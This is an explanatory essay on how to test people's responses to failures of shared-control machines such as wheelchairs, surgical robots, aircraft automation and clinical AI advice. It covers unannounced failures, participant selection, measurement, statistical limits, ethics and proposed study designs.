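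The FDA calls human factors validation testing "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise". It is meant to find confusing controls so they can be fixed, not to measure how often people make mistakes. A test with 15 people will almost certainly reveal a button that confuses one user in three, but a mistake that one user in 100 makes has only a 14% chance of appearing.

### Why ordinary trials reveal little about failure

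People who volunteer to test a robot expect something to go wrong, especially if it already has. This creates a dilemma, according to *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, because researchers need to repeat a failure several times to get a reliable average, but participants who keep meeting the same few failures get better at handling them.

Laboratory machines also fail far more often than real ones. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, the automation got between 10% and 40% of its early decisions wrong. Those error rates suit a study of how people learn to judge a machine, but someone who has just seen a machine get four decisions in ten wrong will watch it more closely than someone whose wheelchair has worked for a year.

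Low stakes in a laboratory can distort results in two ways. Participants in *How Can I Trust You?* trusted and relied on automated driving less during a high-risk drive than during a low-risk one, so a relaxed laboratory may make people look more complacent than they would be in traffic and exaggerate how often they miss a failure. Chen and colleagues think that their simulator startled pilots less than a real emergency would, because the pilots knew they were safe. Laboratory studies may therefore also underestimate how badly people react once they notice a failure.

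Participants often don't represent the people who would use these systems. *Hands-Free Human–Machine Interfaces Using Piezoelectric Sensors and Accelerometers for Simulated Wheelchair Control* tested 12 people in their sixties as a first step, and excluded anyone with impaired movement of the face, hands or arms, which rules out many of the people who need a hands-free control. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* tested trainee pilots. Leblong and colleagues mention a test in which 19 healthy people wore blindfolds to stand in for wheelchair users with poor sight, who may have had years to learn to get around with it.

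*Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) included 12 uninjured people, whose average age was 27, and eight people with spinal cord injuries, whose average age was 45. One of the eight could not use the joystick at all, and another could not use the switches around the headrest. Testing only the uninjured people would not have revealed either problem.

### Making the failure realistic

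Only a participant's first failure is a real surprise. The consent form can state that the equipment may behave unexpectedly, but it should not reveal when or how. Researchers also have to remove accidental clues. Chen and colleagues gave pilots a number-sorting task around the time of each emergency, so the task could have become a warning. To prevent this, they also gave it at uneventful moments and included an ordinary take-off and landing among the eight scenarios.

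Some trials produce unannounced failures by accident. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), people used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot whose software adjusted how much it helped. The software sometimes overrode their commands, and 2.7% of the runs ended unfinished. These failures were unplanned, so the participants could not have been waiting for them. Researchers can collect useful evidence with almost no extra work by logging how people respond to such failures.

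Waiting for natural failures would take far too long. If a wheelchair's controls fail once in 1,000 hours and 20 people each drive for two hours, there is only a 4% chance of seeing a failure. Researchers have to cause the failure, but they can make it rare in each person's experience by scheduling many uneventful sessions before it. They could also have one group meet the failure on the first day and another on the twentieth. Comparing the two groups would show how much people's responses change as they come to rely on the machine.

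Studies of human behaviour also have to cover much longer use than most trials allow. Leblong and colleagues gave drivers five minutes to get used to the assisted wheelchair before the circuits. Owners would have months to form habits, such as making smaller joystick movements or no longer looking at doorposts. Studies also need a delay between training and testing, because people forget what they have learned. The FDA advises against testing immediately after training and suggests a gap of an hour in some cases and days in others. For an emergency that a surgical team practises once a year, a gap of several months would be more realistic.

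Each kind of failure needs its own test because the right response depends on the failure. Releasing the joystick stops a wheelchair that has misread its user's intention, but may not stop one whose controller is no longer responding to the joystick. Testing 20 people on each of the five kinds of mid-task failure, from a machine that stops to one that misreads its user, would take 100 participants if each person experienced only one failure.

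A design that needs fewer people exposes each person to all five kinds of failure on separate days, with the order varied so that each kind comes first for a fifth of the participants. Researchers can then analyse first failures separately from later ones, which happen when people are already suspicious.

Studies should also reproduce the failure with all the alarms it usually sets off. Dana Schulze, who directed aviation safety at the NTSB, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that the combination of alerts 737 MAX crews faced "never got evaluated in the simulator".

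### Good, mediocre and poor machine performance

A machine can mislead its user without breaking down completely. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how people respond to an algorithm at several levels of accuracy. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

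Each participant reviewed ten intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither. Participants performed well if they rated their concern high for patients who had an emergency and low for the others.

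In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the three researchers report that participants did 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. If people without AI rated emergency patients five points higher than other patients, a 100% fall in performance would erase that gap, and a 120% fall would leave the emergency patients rated one point lower.

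Participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The algorithm was wrong on some cases that people without AI found easy.

An average would hide this problem. Suppose an algorithm is right in 95% of cases and improves people's performance by 60% in those, but worsens it by 108% in the other 5%. On average, people would do about 52% better, even though they would miss emergencies when the algorithm was wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore recommend analysing strong, mediocre and poor machine performance separately. They developed this kind of testing, so they have an interest in promoting it, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

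The Ohio State study tested decision support, not shared control. The software gave advice and the participants entered a number. They had no moving machine to push against, and no one was at immediate risk of injury. About 97% of the participants were students. The study's percentages therefore don't predict how often a pilot or wheelchair user would follow a faulty machine.

Researchers can apply the same design to wheelchairs by having the same people drive one that detects a doorpost in time, detects it late, or misplaces it by half a metre. Late detection may be the most informative condition because drivers can easily mistake it for the wheelchair's normal behaviour.

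Few studies have tested people and machines working together, even in nursing. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports on such systems, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI in live work.

### Fatigue, teams and recovery

Most researchers try, with good reason, to keep participants from getting tired. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, tested a shared-control robot arm with 24 wheelchair users, nearly all of whom had limited use of their arms. Because the participants tired at different rates, each made between one and four measured attempts, and the researchers did not ask everyone to try every control.

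Shared control can fail when the user is exhausted. *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics* cites estimates that 43–90% of people with multiple sclerosis have fatigue or weakness. To study this without deliberately exhausting participants, researchers can schedule some sessions in the morning and others at the end of the participant's ordinary day, and let people stop whenever they want.

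In surgery and aviation, the response to a failure also depends on how people work together. Chen and colleagues tested pilots flying alone and acknowledge that a crew might respond differently. A second pilot may notice what the first has missed, but each may also assume the other is dealing with the failure.

Rehearsals of emergencies in robotic surgery show how much teamwork can contribute to delays. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* measured how long teams took to start chest compressions after a simulated cardiac arrest. Over three rounds, the average fell from 58 to 32 seconds. Teams undocked the da Vinci in 21 seconds and another robot in 41, but the difference had no statistically detectable effect on when compressions began. Timing only the undocking would have made the choice of robot seem more important than it was.

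*Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes 20 simulations of an emergency switch to open surgery, during which the time to convert fell by 55%. Slower teams tended to make more errors, many of which were steps done in the wrong order. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, note that no standard procedure for emergency undocking is widely used, so teams from different hospitals may have learned to do the steps in different orders.

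*Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (Ballas, Cesta and colleagues, 2019) used stand-ins for the rest of the operating team. This gives every surgeon the same conditions, which makes comparisons fairer. But the stand-ins know their roles in advance, so the simulation cannot show whether a real nurse would speak up or a real assistant would freeze. Testing complete teams costs more and produces only one result per team.

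Finally, a study has to continue until the person has recovered or failed to. In a stall, a pilot who pulls the stick back in half a second reacts faster than one who takes three seconds to push it forward, but only the slower response is correct. Some people also recover and then repeat the mistake, as when the captain on the earlier Lion Air flight switched the trim motor back on.

### What to measure

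The measurements should follow the steps between the start of the failure and its outcome.

| Question | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| When did the person notice? | Eye tracking, changes in grip, first remark | The first control input may come well after noticing |
| What did they think was wrong? | Interview soon afterwards, with a video replay | People may reconstruct a tidier story than the real one |
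| What did they do? | Log of the person's commands, the machine's commands and the resulting motion | All three need the same clock |
| Did they recover in time? | Stopping distance, height lost, depth of a wrong cut | Researchers must define the point of harm beforehand |
| How stressed or busy were they? | Heart rate, pupil size, a second task, questionnaires | The second task itself takes attention |

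Average reaction times can leave out people who never respond, and they matter most. Chen and colleagues calculated the average from correct responses only and excluded missing ones. That was reasonable for sorting numbers, since they analysed accuracy separately. But if 18 people in a wheelchair trial press the stop switch after one second, and two never press it and go over the kerb, the average calculated this way is still one second. The share of people who stop within the recovery time is a better main result.

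Observers need clear rules too. In the trial by Leblong and colleagues, a collision counted only if two occupational therapists who didn't know whether the assistance was on agreed on it. The FDA recommends recording close calls, in which someone makes a dangerous mistake but corrects it before it causes harm. It also advises against asking participants to think aloud during final testing, because people don't do so in normal use. Interviews alone are not enough, since some users never notice their own errors.

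### Why 20 successful recoveries are not enough

If 20 people face a failure and all of them recover, the true rate of failed recoveries could still be about 14%.

If each person has a probability p of failing to recover, the chance that all n people recover is (1 − p)ⁿ. Researchers usually look for the value of p that would make such a good result only 5% likely. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the solution, which at 95% confidence is:

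p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Participants, all of whom recover | Upper limit on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

If one of the 20 fails to recover, the upper limit rises to about 22%.

If a study tests the same 20 people five times each, the 100 results are not independent, because people learn from each failure and someone who is slow once will probably be slow again. Chen and colleagues found that lasting differences between pilots accounted for about 29% of the remaining variation in how much their responses slowed. If each person's recoveries were correlated to a similar degree, the 100 trials would give only about as much information as 46 independent ones, even without any learning.

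Comparing two designs takes even more people. If a new stop switch reduced failed recoveries from 30% to 10%, researchers would need to test about 62 people with each switch to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring how much distance or time was left can reveal smaller improvements. However, estimating the chance of a rare accident from those measurements requires an assumption about how the worst cases are distributed, which a small trial cannot check.

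The limits in the table apply only to people like the participants. If researchers exclude everyone who has trouble steering, even 299 successful recoveries give no assurance about those users.

### Simulators, incident video and recorded use

Simulators let researchers study failures that could kill someone in real use, and repeat them under identical conditions. They can't fully reproduce fear, although Chen et al. suggest adding pressure by having participants' colleagues watch or by assessing their performance. They also reproduce only the effects their designers thought to include.

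Video of real incidents shows what people do in actual danger. A camera on a bus might show whether a wheelchair user let go of the joystick, reached for a switch or tried to grab a railing. But cameras capture only some incidents, and footage of the worst is more likely to be kept and studied. Successful recoveries usually leave nothing to investigate, so video gives a poor estimate of how often people fail. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* notes that even in hospitals, staff rarely record the exact timing of an emergency.

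Recordings of ordinary use can supply those missing successes. A wheelchair's log could show how fast its user drives near kerbs, how often they override the assistance, and how quickly they normally release the joystick. Researchers could then run the experiment at the speeds and distances people choose in ordinary use. If people respond much more slowly in incident videos than in the simulator, the simulator is probably too easy.

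### Protecting participants without excluding them

No experiment should expose anyone to a real risk of serious injury, so researchers have to simulate the danger while keeping the loss of control convincing. Leblong and colleagues used flexible plastic walls that moved when a wheelchair hit them. Their chair also kept its normal safeguard of stopping when the driver released the joystick. A study that disables this safeguard needs another way to stop the chair, one that works independently of the software under test.

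To surprise participants with a failure, researchers have to keep some details secret. Withholding the time and type of failure is easier to justify than lying about the purpose of the study, so researchers should mislead people only if a vague description would spoil the result. An ethics committee has to approve the plan, and participants must know that they can leave at any time. Leblong and colleagues gave volunteers ten days to think before they signed the consent form.

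After a study, researchers have to explain what they hid and why. Chen and colleagues told pilots about all the simulated events after the last scenario. A debriefing should make clear that the researchers caused the machine's failure deliberately, particularly to wheelchair users, who have to trust a similar machine on the way home. Participants who feel misled should be able to withdraw their data.

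Leaving disabled people out of a trial protects them while it runs, but may put them in greater danger later if the product goes on sale before anyone like them has tested it. The trial by Leblong and colleagues excluded chin-control users and people who had trouble driving. A later study needs to include both groups, with lower speeds and closer supervision.

People who have difficulty understanding a consent form can also take part. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) evaluated a chair for people who may not be allowed a powered wheelchair because of their impairments. In *People with intellectual and multiple disabilities access leisure, communication, and daily activities*, researchers demonstrated the equipment, checked that each person was willing, and asked a legal representative to sign. If a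 study includes a failure that participants aren't warned about, researchers could tell the representative beforehand and ask whether it would distress the participant.

Some adjustments for disabled participants would undermine a test of how users handle a failure. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) tested three wheelchair users without a time limit, allowed the experimenter to guide and encourage them, and replaced long questionnaires with an interview. Replacing the questionnaires does no harm, but guidance during the failure would hide whether the user could cope alone. Researchers should therefore guide participants during training and stay silent once the failure begins, unless they have to intervene.

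Finding participants is easier when researchers go to them. Goldau and colleagues ran their study at a trade fair for rehabilitation and care. *Evaluating Assistive Technologies on a Trade Fair* (2024) reports that the participants were enthusiastic and glad to be included. People who can travel to a trade fair may be healthier than those who can't, so a study should also offer home visits.

### A feasible study for each field

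**Surgery.** Thirty complete surgical teams could operate on plastic knees using a robotic saw with a virtual boundary. A water-filled tube would replace the artery behind the joint. Researchers would tell the teams that the study compares ways of planning a knee replacement. Each team would operate on six knees over two days, a week apart.

On the fifth knee, 15 teams would work with a bone map that shifts by 4 mm without an alarm. The other 15 would have a boundary that stops resisting during a cut. Each session would continue until the team had corrected the problem or finished with ordinary instruments. The study would mainly measure how far the saw went outside the plan, who noticed the problem first, and how long the team took to finish safely. Even if all 15 teams in a group recovered, the true failure rate could still be 18%, so the study could expose dangerous habits but could not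 show that the robot was safe.

Airline pilots already train regularly in simulators, so it would be practical to test 60 two-pilot crews. Each crew would fly for a long time without incident before an angle-of-attack sensor gave a false reading. Software would then push the nose down for the 30 crews flying by hand, and the autopilot would disconnect for the other 30. The false reading would also cause a stall warning and conflicting speed displays for all 60 crews.

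Half of each group would fly at the start of a working day and half at the end. Researchers would compare the height lost, the time to the first correct action, and the share of crews that returned to stable flight. Comparing the groups would help show whether having their hands on the controls helps pilots or leaves them struggling against the software, provided the two failures were about equally dangerous. The airline would have to agree not to use the results to judge individual pilots, who might otherwise refuse to take part or fly more cautiously than usual.

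The wheelchair study could recruit 45 regular users, of whom 15 drive by hand, 15 by chin and 15 by breath. The group would include people who cannot steer safely without help. Participants would use a commercial obstacle-avoidance system in daily life for four weeks while the chair recorded their driving. They would then drive at 3 km/h in a large, level hall, where a painted line would represent the edge of a kerb.

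With the manufacturer's help, researchers would cause one unannounced failure as the chair approached the line. For a third of the users in each group, the assistance would switch off. For another third, it would steer towards the line, and for the rest, the chair would keep moving after a stop command. A separate circuit would cut the motors half a metre beyond the line, and a therapist would hold a second stop switch.

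The main result would be whether the user stopped before the line. With only five people for each combination of control and failure, the study could not compare all nine combinations reliably. It could still show, for example, that chin-control users cannot reach the stop switch once the chair starts to turn. The therapist could then move the switch within their reach before they went home.
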